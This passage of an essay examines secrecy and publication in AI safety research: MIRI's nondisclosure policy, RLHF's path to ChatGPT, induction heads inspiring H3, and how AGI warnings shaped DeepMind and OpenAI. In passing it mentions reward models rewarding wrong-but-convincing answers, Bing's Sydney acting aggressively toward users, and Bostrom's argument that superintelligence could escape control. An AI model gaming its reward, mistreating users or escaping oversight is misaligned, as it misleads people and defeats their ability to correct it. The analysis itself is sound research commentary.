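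This is the most original part of the case, and it doesn't depend on the insights really being dangerous. Soares says it helped to tell colleagues about a fear before examining it, and to examine it before telling the world, even when the fear turned out to be silly. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of researchers' own reports, with no comparison between closed retreats and open ones. MIRI wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that small research retreats in general seem to produce unusually good conversations, presumably in large part because they are novel and have a fixed length. Novelty and fixed length may also explain some of the freedom that researchers felt in 2018. The benefit also requires privacy only during the conversation, so a group could still publish most of what it found a few months later.

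Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists did well to ignore these and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations. Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it had written them, so he doubted they were getting much from his "ramblings". MIRI also preferred to spend its time finishing the work rather than explaining it.

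This reason fits awkwardly with his first. If outsiders can do nothing with an early result, they can't use it to build dangerous AI either, so withholding it does little harm but also protects little. The two reasons are compatible if somebody might later develop the result into something powerful. But then a group that waits until its ideas are clear will publish them when they are most useful to everybody, including the people it worries about.

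Soares answers that MIRI could choose its recipients later, when it knew more. It could give a finding to the public, to other closed safety groups, or to a security-conscious project committed to the common good. He admits that the later MIRI releases a result, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely it is that somebody has already wasted effort rediscovering it. His post sets no deadline for reconsidering withheld results.

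### The concession about timelines

Soares concedes that the danger of advancing AI capabilities matters less if AGI is near. If the deep learning of 2018 was close to AGI, MIRI's theories would have no time to influence how it was built, and most of their value would come from what they could do directly for deep-learning systems. Many people at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible. But opinions there differed, and Soares would not commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

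People who expect AGI soon usually have more reason to guard what they know, because knowing how to build an existing system could save a rival months. For slow theoretical work, short timelines instead weaken the case for secrecy, because an insight that takes ten years to become useful can't speed up something that arrives in five. Short timelines do support another of Soares's reasons, that MIRI was in a hurry and explaining its work to others took time. An organisation in his position could therefore believe that AGI is close and still publish little, but it should then say that it is saving effort, because the danger of publication would be a poor explanation.

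In hindsight, the concession deserved more weight than Soares gave it. Gradient descent, which MIRI was trying to replace, still trains the leading AI models. For MIRI's secret work to have made those models more dangerous, somebody would have had to take an idea from MIRI's quite different approach and apply it to deep learning within a few years. That was possible, but it was never the most likely way for the work to matter.

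### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017, recalls that researchers were discouraged from discussing their work with one another in her last months there, although the policy was supposed to let them speak freely. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) says that the institute became very secretive after its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI that teaches reasoning skills.) By her account, many researchers worked on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and others were told not to ask what their colleagues were doing, because a colleague on a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were to describe their own work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also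 says that MIRI discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when AI would arrive.

In a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argues that such secrecy hides the evidence needed to judge whether it is necessary. MIRI asked a great deal of employees and donors because of what it might achieve, but withheld the information that would have let them assess its potential, on the grounds that the information was dangerous. They could not check that claim either. Taylor also objects that MIRI constantly encouraged her to think about the harm that publishing could do, but never to think as carefully about the harm that concealment could do.

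A misunderstanding between Taylor and Soares shows one effect of this secrecy. Taylor recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already in print and only had to be assembled. He declined to explain how, saying that would be dangerous, and encouraged her to work it out herself. She took him to mean that MIRI knew of a design that would work. Soares has since replied that he never thought the claim about the pieces was likely to be true, and that he didn't expect either of them to find a workable design. A few more questions would probably have cleared this up in an open organisation, but when people are known to keep secrets, a refusal to elaborate can suggest that there is a secret.

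Some readers of Taylor's essays replied that rules like these are ordinary. People who do classified work for governments are often forbidden to discuss a project with members of their own team, or even to admit that certain projects exist. This needn't imply distrust, since everybody makes mistakes occasionally and a person who knows less can give away less. Another reader pointed out that by the time an organisation discovers it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start training people to keep it.

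Taylor answered that the rule against asking protected almost nothing. It concealed only who had a secret project, and knowing that would hardly help anyone build an AI. MIRI could have let people say they were working on something secret without saying what it was. This would have kept the research just as safe and left colleagues free to talk about everything else. Her answer is convincing about that one rule, but it doesn't show that MIRI was wrong to restrict the contents of projects to the people working on them. The comparison with classified work mainly supports that restriction.

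Replying to Taylor's first essay, Soares said he believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he felt misunderstood in several places. In the comments on her second essay, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He remembered the arrangement coming from the researchers. Some of them wanted closed projects, long discussions followed about whether even the list of participants was private, and he told people to come to him if they were having trouble, so that everyone could get back to work. Taylor remembered hearing the rule from above at a meeting and objecting to it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

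The recollections agree that MIRI had closed projects by 2017, that people there worried about revealing who belonged to them, and that Soares acted as the go-between. They disagree about whether the leadership imposed a rule and how strict it was, and recollections published four years later can't settle that. Taylor had left more than a year before the 2018 announcement, so she can't say how the institute worked under the official policy.

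She had a psychotic episode a few months after leaving, and believes that secrecy contributed to it because she could not talk about frightening possibilities that her job required her to consider. She also mentions sleep loss and psychedelic drugs, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander blamed other influences. Whatever the cause, her account suggests that staff lacked support. The closest thing to it that she remembers MIRI offering was a referral to someone who could teach her how to keep secrets. One reader suggested that an organisation that gives its staff alarming secrets should also give them someone other than a manager to discuss them with.

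### Which of the costs came true

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere and do less to speed up their work. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the institute deserved support. Secrecy would also cause social friction and administrative work. He planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment through workshops, internships and a summer programme, and he wasn't much worried about slowing outsiders down. He thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the other drawbacks.

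MIRI had no apparent shortage of funds after the decision, but it relied heavily on one foundation. Its December 2020 update listed about $6.4 million of support received that year, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million, part of which went on moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI judged the support strong enough to skip a formal fundraiser. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of the money, more than two-thirds. The figures show that an institute with an established reputation could keep a few large funders while hiding most of its work, but not whether a new group could do the same, or what smaller donors would have given if they had been able to see more.

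The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Some staff on the secret projects left in 2020, but MIRI says this was because its new direction did not suit their skills. Secrecy may have deterred good applicants before then, but MIRI would have no record of people who chose not to apply.

The loss of feedback was probably more serious. When the research failed, Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Informed outsiders might have been able to tell, although they had often misunderstood MIRI's published papers. The policy left MIRI to work out the cause without their help.

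If the work was a dead end, other researchers lost little by not having its results, but they also didn't learn that it was a dead end, or why. A safety group that tries the same approach today would have to discover the obstacles for itself. Soares had mentioned duplicated effort as a drawback of late release, but he was thinking of successes that others might find independently. Researchers also duplicate failures, which seldom contain anything that MIRI would need to hide.

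Taylor's account is the best evidence of social friction, though it describes the period before the official policy. If it is even roughly right, privacy did some harm to conversation between colleagues, which it was meant to improve.

### From secret research to public campaigning

Soares had expected the policy to speed up research significantly on net. In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment with its concrete results. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the secret work he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI announced that it was scaling the work back and looking for other approaches. Some researchers stayed to try to rescue it, and Soares still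 had some hope for the theory behind it.

The programme's failure removes the main practical argument for keeping the research private. MIRI had accepted the drawbacks of secrecy in return for faster progress, and the progress was too slow for its own purposes. But the failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake. Soares had called the programme "blue sky" research, most such research fails, and open work on alignment had not solved the problem either. Nobody can say whether openness would have made MIRI's progress faster or slower.

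Over the next few years MIRI began to share more of its thinking, because it had become less sure which approach was best and more convinced that candid discussion in the wider community would help. One document it released was a draft Yudkowsky had written in 2017. Some staff had wanted to publish it for years but had never managed a revision they were happy with, so they eventually released it almost unedited. The delay came from trouble with revision rather than from any danger in publishing, and a policy of keeping research private by default does nothing to shorten such delays.

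MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives its new top priority as public communication and policy change. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Its communications strategy of the same year states the objective more bluntly, as persuading the major powers to shut down such development worldwide. Technical alignment research now ranked below policy, communications and research on how governments could enforce limits on AI.

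The 2018 policy assumed that MIRI could stay silent because it had no audience to win over. Soares wrote then that MIRI was not trying to persuade or influence anybody, and that plenty of other people were already doing so. That assumption no longer held once MIRI wanted governments to stop an industry, because it then had to explain its reasons. MIRI's 2024 strategy update calls honest and candid communication a good default. This candour mostly concerns arguments about risk, so MIRI can still keep its technical results private.

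Yudkowsky and Soares later made their case in a book. By November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) had replied to it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize. They treat Yudkowsky as the central figure of the AI safety community and complain that the community has no single standard argument to answer. Soares had decided in 2018 that explaining MIRI's views to the world was a poor use of its time, but by 2025 he and Yudkowsky had become two of their field's best-known public advocates.

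### What outsiders can judge

People who never saw the secret research can still believe MIRI's statement that it largely failed, since MIRI had a strong incentive to claim success. They can also judge the reasons for secrecy that Soares gave in 2018, which he published in full.

Outsiders can't judge how good the private research was. Taylor doubts that it was as good as what MIRI had published earlier, but she left before most of it was done, and she grants that disillusionment may have affected her view. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his personal opinion, has called the published agent foundations research a "slam dunk" for its time and says that many of its ideas became foundational. An employee's praise is weak evidence by itself, but readers can check it against the papers.

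Outsiders also cannot treat the work MIRI did publish as a sample of the rest, because MIRI warned readers that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. It continued to release some theory under the policy. In 2020 this included Cartesian frames, a new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when perhaps none of one's hypotheses is exactly true.

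The danger of the results is harder still to assess. Nobody has pointed to a gain in capabilities that came from MIRI's secret programme, but this is equally likely whether the policy kept something dangerous from spreading or there was nothing dangerous to spread. The programme's failure doesn't show which is true, because a method that doesn't help make AI safe could still include an idea that makes AI more powerful.

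Outsiders can't assume that MIRI withheld a given result because it thought the result was dangerous. The policy covered results that might be hazardous, but also results that nobody had taken the time to explain. In the 2018 post, Soares mentions that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an AI could justifiably trust the successors it builds. He says that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", because he was no longer putting much time into writing papers. MIRI could have stated how many results it was holding back for each reason, at almost no risk.

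Taylor points out that people can sometimes prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it. Mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries kept their methods secret but used them to win public contests, which showed rivals that the methods worked. This works when research lets its owner do something new, which MIRI's did not. By Soares's own description, people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract argument, with little demonstration. The only real check on such research is to let somebody read it. MIRI could have shown its results in confidence to a few competent people with no stake in the institute and published their verdict. These readers might also have helped Soares work out why the research failed.

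## Alignment research that also improved AI capabilities

MIRI kept most of its results private, so outsiders can't trace what they might have led to. Published alignment research is easier to trace, and two examples help test Soares's warning that an insight can make unforeseen discoveries possible. OpenAI researchers developed a way to train AI on human judgements, which the company later used in ChatGPT. Anthropic researchers worked out how language models continue a repeated pattern, and a group based mainly at Stanford drew on their finding to design a faster kind of model.

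### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to do things that people like but can't define. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is more helpful. OpenAI applied the method to language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, in four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
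2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and people mark the ones they prefer.
3. A separate "reward model" learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
4. The language model practises on further requests, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that its answers score higher.

If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model puts the probability that a person will prefer the first at

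1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

and its training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A lead of one point means a 73% chance. The reward model can then score far more answers than anyone could afford to have people read. It also learns its teachers' blind spots, so an answer that looks right but is wrong can still score well.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He and his colleagues published a successful first version in 2017, but a trial with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then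 assembled a larger team, which built much of the necessary infrastructure and finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

OpenAI reported in its 2022 InstructGPT paper that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By this measure, the training improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size would have. But people's preferences don't show that the smaller model knew more or reasoned better. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the human-written examples used in the first step.

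OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained in much the same way, in November 2022. By February 2023, analysts were reporting that it had gained users faster than any previous consumer product.

Most of this work happened inside OpenAI. The company could have built ChatGPT without publishing the 2017 paper, because it employed people who had developed the method. If RLHF brought AGI closer, the main cause was the decision to do the research at a company that could sell the results. Publication mostly affected how quickly rivals could follow.

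### Whether RLHF did more good than harm

Christiano defends the work on RLHF as a necessary first step, because more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same technical ingredients. He also thought it would be hard to interest people in the deeper failures of RLHF before anyone had built it and seen them happen. One objection is that RLHF hides problems by training away behaviour that looks bad. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, and that developers would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. He also doubts that holding back would have gained much time. He thinks people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

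In a footnote he added much later, he "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thinks it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but both are guesses.

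His main critic in the comments was more concerned about the money that ChatGPT attracted. The critic argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. The critic attributed most of this effect to RLHF, calling it roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use. He argued that people had not realised how good language models already were, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

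Their estimates were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that the increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one if it lasted only a year. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money drawn in by ChatGPT seemed more likely than most AI spending to go directly into building AGI. The critic worried even more that ChatGPT had brought in additional competitors. If more competitors and closer races can lead developers to take fewer precautions, as the race models predict, these estimates in weeks don't capture all of the harm.

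They also disagreed about whether a simpler method would have worked as well as RLHF. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested RLHF brought a real but modest improvement. But in February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic took this as a sign that the next-best method did not produce a saleable product. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not.

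One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. This seems the most plausible reading, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries a lot about its worst answers, which hardly affect its scores on tests of average quality. The evidence is still poor, because OpenAI may have changed other things between its two models and the account of Sydney's training was a guess.

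How long others would have taken to develop RLHF is just as uncertain. Christiano was sure that somebody would have done it once it mattered commercially, and thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have made something equally good. The critic replied that no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF by then except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. The critic added that Schulman also had safety motives, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. No one can settle this from the historical record, because after 2017 anyone in the field who might have invented the method independently could read about it.

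The benefit to safety was smaller than Christiano had hoped. He had expected the more ambitious methods to give interesting results on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the work meant to build on RLHF failed even with GPT-3. He concedes that safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas better suited to small models. This weakens his case more than the $10 billion does, because an early start was the main thing that safety was supposed to gain. Safety researchers still gained a usable way to correct ordinary faults, and practical experience with the method. Whether that was worth a few days or a few months depends on the value of the experience, which nobody has a way to measure. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) still gives RLHF as its example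 of work that is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities.

### From induction heads to a faster architecture

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. Most language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and use components called attention heads to carry information forward from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that work together to continue a pattern. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the first head labels each token with the token before it, so "sat" is labelled "cat". The second, called the induction head, starts from the latest "cat", finds the earlier token with that label, "sat", and makes "sat" more likely to come next. This works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together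 in training.

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, suspected that induction heads caused most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input without further training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 models, it improved suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

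"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gave several safety reasons for the research. If people understood how a model produced its outputs, they might be able to correct the model more systematically. In-context learning also makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long input, and dangerous behaviour might appear in training as suddenly as this ability did.

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the finding to investigate why state space models were worse at language than models that use attention. State space models carry a running summary of the text forward, while attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. When a text doubles in length, attention takes about four times as much computation, but a state space model takes only slightly more than twice as much.

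They tested small two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special token appears twice in a sequence of 30, and the model has to recall which token followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as *a* 2, *c* 4, *b* 3, and has to give the number that goes with a letter. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space models, and H3 was the new design:

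| Task | Random guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5.0% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25.0% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not reliably recall what had followed a particular token, or compare tokens at different places in a text, so they built H3 to do both. One part of an H3 layer shifts the sequence along by one step, so the layer can check which token came before the current one. If 2 follows *a*, for example, a multiplication passes the 2 to another part of the layer, which stores it. When *a* appears again, a further multiplication releases the 2. The shift does much the same job as the attention head that labels each token with the one before it.

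The group then trained models of about 125 million parameters on real text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues emphasise that H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by one point. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers beat the transformer by 0.8, so most of the gain came from mixing the two kinds of layer, an idea other researchers had already published. H3 made a much larger difference without attention layers, improving on the older state space models by 3 to 3.9 points. A larger mixed model, with 1.3 billion parameters, also produced text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That speed comes from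 the running summary, which state space models had before anyone described induction heads.

Anthropic's work influenced the design. Fu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues as their reason for thinking that their test tasks matter to in-context learning, and they write that research of this kind "informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages". But they took the multiplications from linear attention, a variant of ordinary attention that needs less computation, and they credit associative recall to a 2016 paper. According to *Zoology* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, researchers were testing neural networks on a very similar task by 2014, and interest in associative memory goes back to 1969.

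The Stanford group could therefore have discovered much of the weakness with a test that was years old. Olsson and colleagues gave them good reason to believe that such an artificial test mattered for real language, and so that it was worth designing a layer to pass it. This was useful, but it was one of several contributions that were already public. Without it, somebody would probably have reached a similar design within a year or two. That is a guess, because the people best placed to do so could all read Anthropic's paper, and we can't see how long they would have taken without it.

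Olsson and colleagues' research also influenced H3's successor, Hyena. Hyena's acknowledgements, quoted in the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), list that research among the contributions without which the project "would not have been possible". Acknowledgements are often generous, so this doesn't prove much, but the experiments are more revealing. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reports that models which did better at associative recall also tended to predict real text better. It suggests that quick tests on models with one or two layers might predict how a design will perform at full scale. If so, the most important spillover is a way to screen new architectures without training them at full scale, which could remain useful after H3 and Hyena are no longer used. The paper also reports that a single Hyena layer could perform associative recall but leaves the explanation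 to future work, so research that improved understanding of transformers had helped to produce a model its designers did not fully understand.

Publication also let other researchers test and extend the original finding. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled the induction heads in three language models and tested them on predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little or no difference. Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for larger models, though the new evidence covers only artificial sequences.

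*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the heads form. In a simplified transformer, changes along only three directions in the model's parameter space account for the appearance of an induction head, and the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the input's length. Results like these could eventually help people predict sudden changes in training, one of the original safety concerns. They do not yet make any model safer, so most of the hoped-for benefit of publication still depends on future research.

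### The debate over publishing interpretability research

H3 alarmed some people in AI safety, and their discussion of it on Twitter was one of the reasons Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Hobbhahn and Chan list the usual benefits of publication, such as outside criticism and new recruits, and add that it gives academics a career reason to join the field. But interpretability research can also suggest new architectures, and its tools can help developers improve a model faster. Most machine-learning researchers who read a published result will care more about capabilities than about alignment.

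They also suspect that these benefits and risks grow together, so the lack of capability gains so far may mean that interpretability isn't yet good enough to be much use for anything. One commenter compared the theory of neural networks with quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan asked for opinions, disagreed in part, noting that most existing techniques for making a model more interpretable also make it perform worse.

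Hobbhahn and Chan recommend differential publishing, in which riskier work goes to a smaller audience. Researchers would first show a fundamental insight about neural networks to a few trusted people. They could post less sensitive work on forums whose readers mostly care about alignment, and send the safest work to academic conferences. Methods that only detect something inside a model carry less risk than fundamental insights, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little.

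Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought this gave too much weight to publication. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should usually have chosen a different project. Casper made a similar point, and the history of RLHF supports it, since secrecy would not have kept OpenAI from using its own method. Nanda also worried that caution would paralyse newcomers, whose first projects almost never matter either way. Another commenter argued that publication helps safety on balance because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. But this imbalance also means that many more people are looking for commercial uses of each result, which could support the opposite conclusion.

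An academic at the University of Melbourne pointed out that his colleagues would publish something anyway. If alignment researchers persuaded them to work on interpretability, they would probably choose topics that also helped capabilities, but this would still be better than their current work. That is a good argument for recruiting academics who now work on capabilities, but a weaker one for a safety group releasing its own most fundamental result.

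Both sides cited past research but counted different things. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that the work on induction heads was a core motivation, but of no case where making a network more interpretable had made it more capable. In a comment on the case study of H3, Chan added that authors had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but that as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Another commenter replied that interpretability had done even less for alignment, and could name only one new alignment method that came from it, a technique for steering a model by adjusting its internal activity. Others suggested two more. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements", but its count includes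 informal analysis that a stricter one would leave out.

These lists contain examples that people remembered, so they can't be used to estimate how often alignment research improves capabilities. A proper estimate would require tracing all the later work that built on a fixed set of safety papers. This would still miss uses inside companies that publish nothing, and it would also require estimating what would have happened without each paper.

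Hobbhahn and Chan warn that a few publications will probably account for most of the good and most of the harm. If one paper in a hundred leads to a major gain in capabilities, a group that publishes 20 papers has an 82% chance of seeing no such gain, and may wrongly conclude that publishing is safe. Chan accepted that this weakened his own reassurance, since a single advance inspired by interpretability could matter a great deal.

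The work on induction heads would have been a hard case for differential publishing. It was a fundamental insight about transformers, so a cautious reviewer would have shared it only with trusted researchers. That would probably have excluded the group that built H3, but also Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zürich, who explained how induction heads form. Nobody could have predicted at the time that either group would be likely to use the work.

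Soares favoured sharing within a larger group. If he could coordinate everyone, he would create a thriving interpretability community that shared its findings freely among its members but with no one else, and promised not to use them for capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. Such a promise would be hardest for Anthropic, which in 2023 published more interpretability research than anyone else and also trained models for sale. Some commenters suspected its interpretability team felt pressure to produce results that would help the rest of the company, while others believed the team chose its own research freely. The community would have to trust Anthropic to ignore useful findings by its own staff, or exclude the company and lose its largest contributor.

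## Publishing forecasts and warnings about advanced AI

Safety groups hesitate to release some information even though it contains no technical results. A forecast that AGI is ten years away doesn't show anybody how to build it, but it may encourage somebody to try. Jessica Taylor recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that people at MIRI discouraged her from writing a blog post with her forecast for this reason. She says they thought a real conversation about timelines among "rationalists", the community that had grown up around MIRI's ideas, would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous.

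At a conference in early 2017, another guest told Taylor that a "short timelines bug" was going around, because a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. Taylor was not persuaded. She says people tried hard to convince her that AGI was near and that she was endangering the world by discussing AI openly, even in the abstract.

Taylor's post would therefore probably have put AGI further off than her colleagues did, which gives a would-be competitor less reason to hurry. But the objection was to the conversation it might start, not to her estimate. A sceptical post can draw replies from people who think AGI is close, whose best arguments may describe which methods are working. This worry about an attention hazard is coherent, but discouraging a dissenting forecast also removed a check on the belief in short timelines that motivated MIRI's secrecy.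 Taylor later published similar work and invites readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it is.

Besides giving a date, a full warning about AGI tells readers that it is possible, that it may come soon, and that whoever builds it first will be enormously powerful. A researcher may conclude that the problem is worth a career, and an investor that the investment could pay off within a lifetime. Someone who distrusts the field's current leaders may conclude that a more responsible person should build AGI first. This reader may sincerely believe that AGI is dangerous, and a stronger belief in the warning gives them more reason to compete.

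### The founders who listened

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, held an annual AI conference, the Singularity Summit. According to LittleSis, an online database of connections among powerful people, the investor Peter Thiel funded the conference, and Hassabis met him there and secured his backing for DeepMind. Thiel also gave MIRI early funding, according to a review in the New Statesman (2025).

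This is good evidence that Yudkowsky's circle helped DeepMind find money, but the founders already had the idea. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, Hassabis recalls that Legg was writing blog posts predicting the arrival of AGI around the time they started, when almost nobody worked on AI and everyone thought it was a dead end. An investor who disagreed was valuable in 2010, and it isn't known whether DeepMind would have found another, or how much later. Later accounts tend to exaggerate such contributions. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who worries about AI risk, is sometimes listed among DeepMind's original funders, but he missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. The Summit attracted enthusiasts as well as people worried about AI, so it isn't clear that a warning brought Hassabis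 and Thiel together.

A warning about advanced AI seems to have encouraged the founding of OpenAI, a new competitor in the field. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control, and that the first project to build one might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog early in 2015. In a May email to Musk, later made public in their litigation, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December, with themselves as co-chairs.

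DeepMind found its first big investor through Yudkowsky's conference. Google bought it in 2014, and DeepMind under Google became a reason for people who had read Bostrom to start another company. Musk later repeated the pattern. Early in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on more powerful models. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development* points out that only a few months later he launched his own company to compete with the leading laboratories.

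In a February 2023 post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was not respectable, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman was answering Yudkowsky, one of his company's fiercest critics, and must have enjoyed telling him that he had sped up the AGI he wants stopped. Nobody can check the opinion that Yudkowsky did this "more than anyone else". The remark about OpenAI's founding deserves more weight because Altman was there. But his email of May 2015 mentions Google and not Yudkowsky, and eight years later he may have exaggerated one influence among many.

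The evidence supports the claim that warnings affected who entered the field early and how they saw their work. It does not show that the companies would not exist without those warnings, much less that nobody else would be building AGI. Neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images in 2012. Large technology companies were soon hiring the people who understood them, and had commercial reasons to continue regardless of any warnings that AI could end the world.

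People in AI safety disagree about whether that was a disaster. Yudkowsky has said that OpenAI's launch trashed humanity's chances of survival. Others reply that without these founders, AGI might have come from a hedge fund or an ordinary technology company with no interest in safety, which would have been worse. This reply is reasonably convincing for DeepMind, if its founders changed how Google did something it would have done anyway. It is less convincing for OpenAI, which its founders created as an alternative to DeepMind, the existing leader. DeepMind kept operating, so OpenAI's launch added a competitor.

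The wording of a warning may affect whether it encourages readers to build advanced AI. "Whoever builds this first will control the future" gives ambitious readers a reason to try, while the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies that the winner would gain nothing. But readers can accept only part of a message. Thiel helped fund the early warnings and now, according to the New Statesman, says that regulating AI hastens the Antichrist.

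### Three forecasts and how their authors released them

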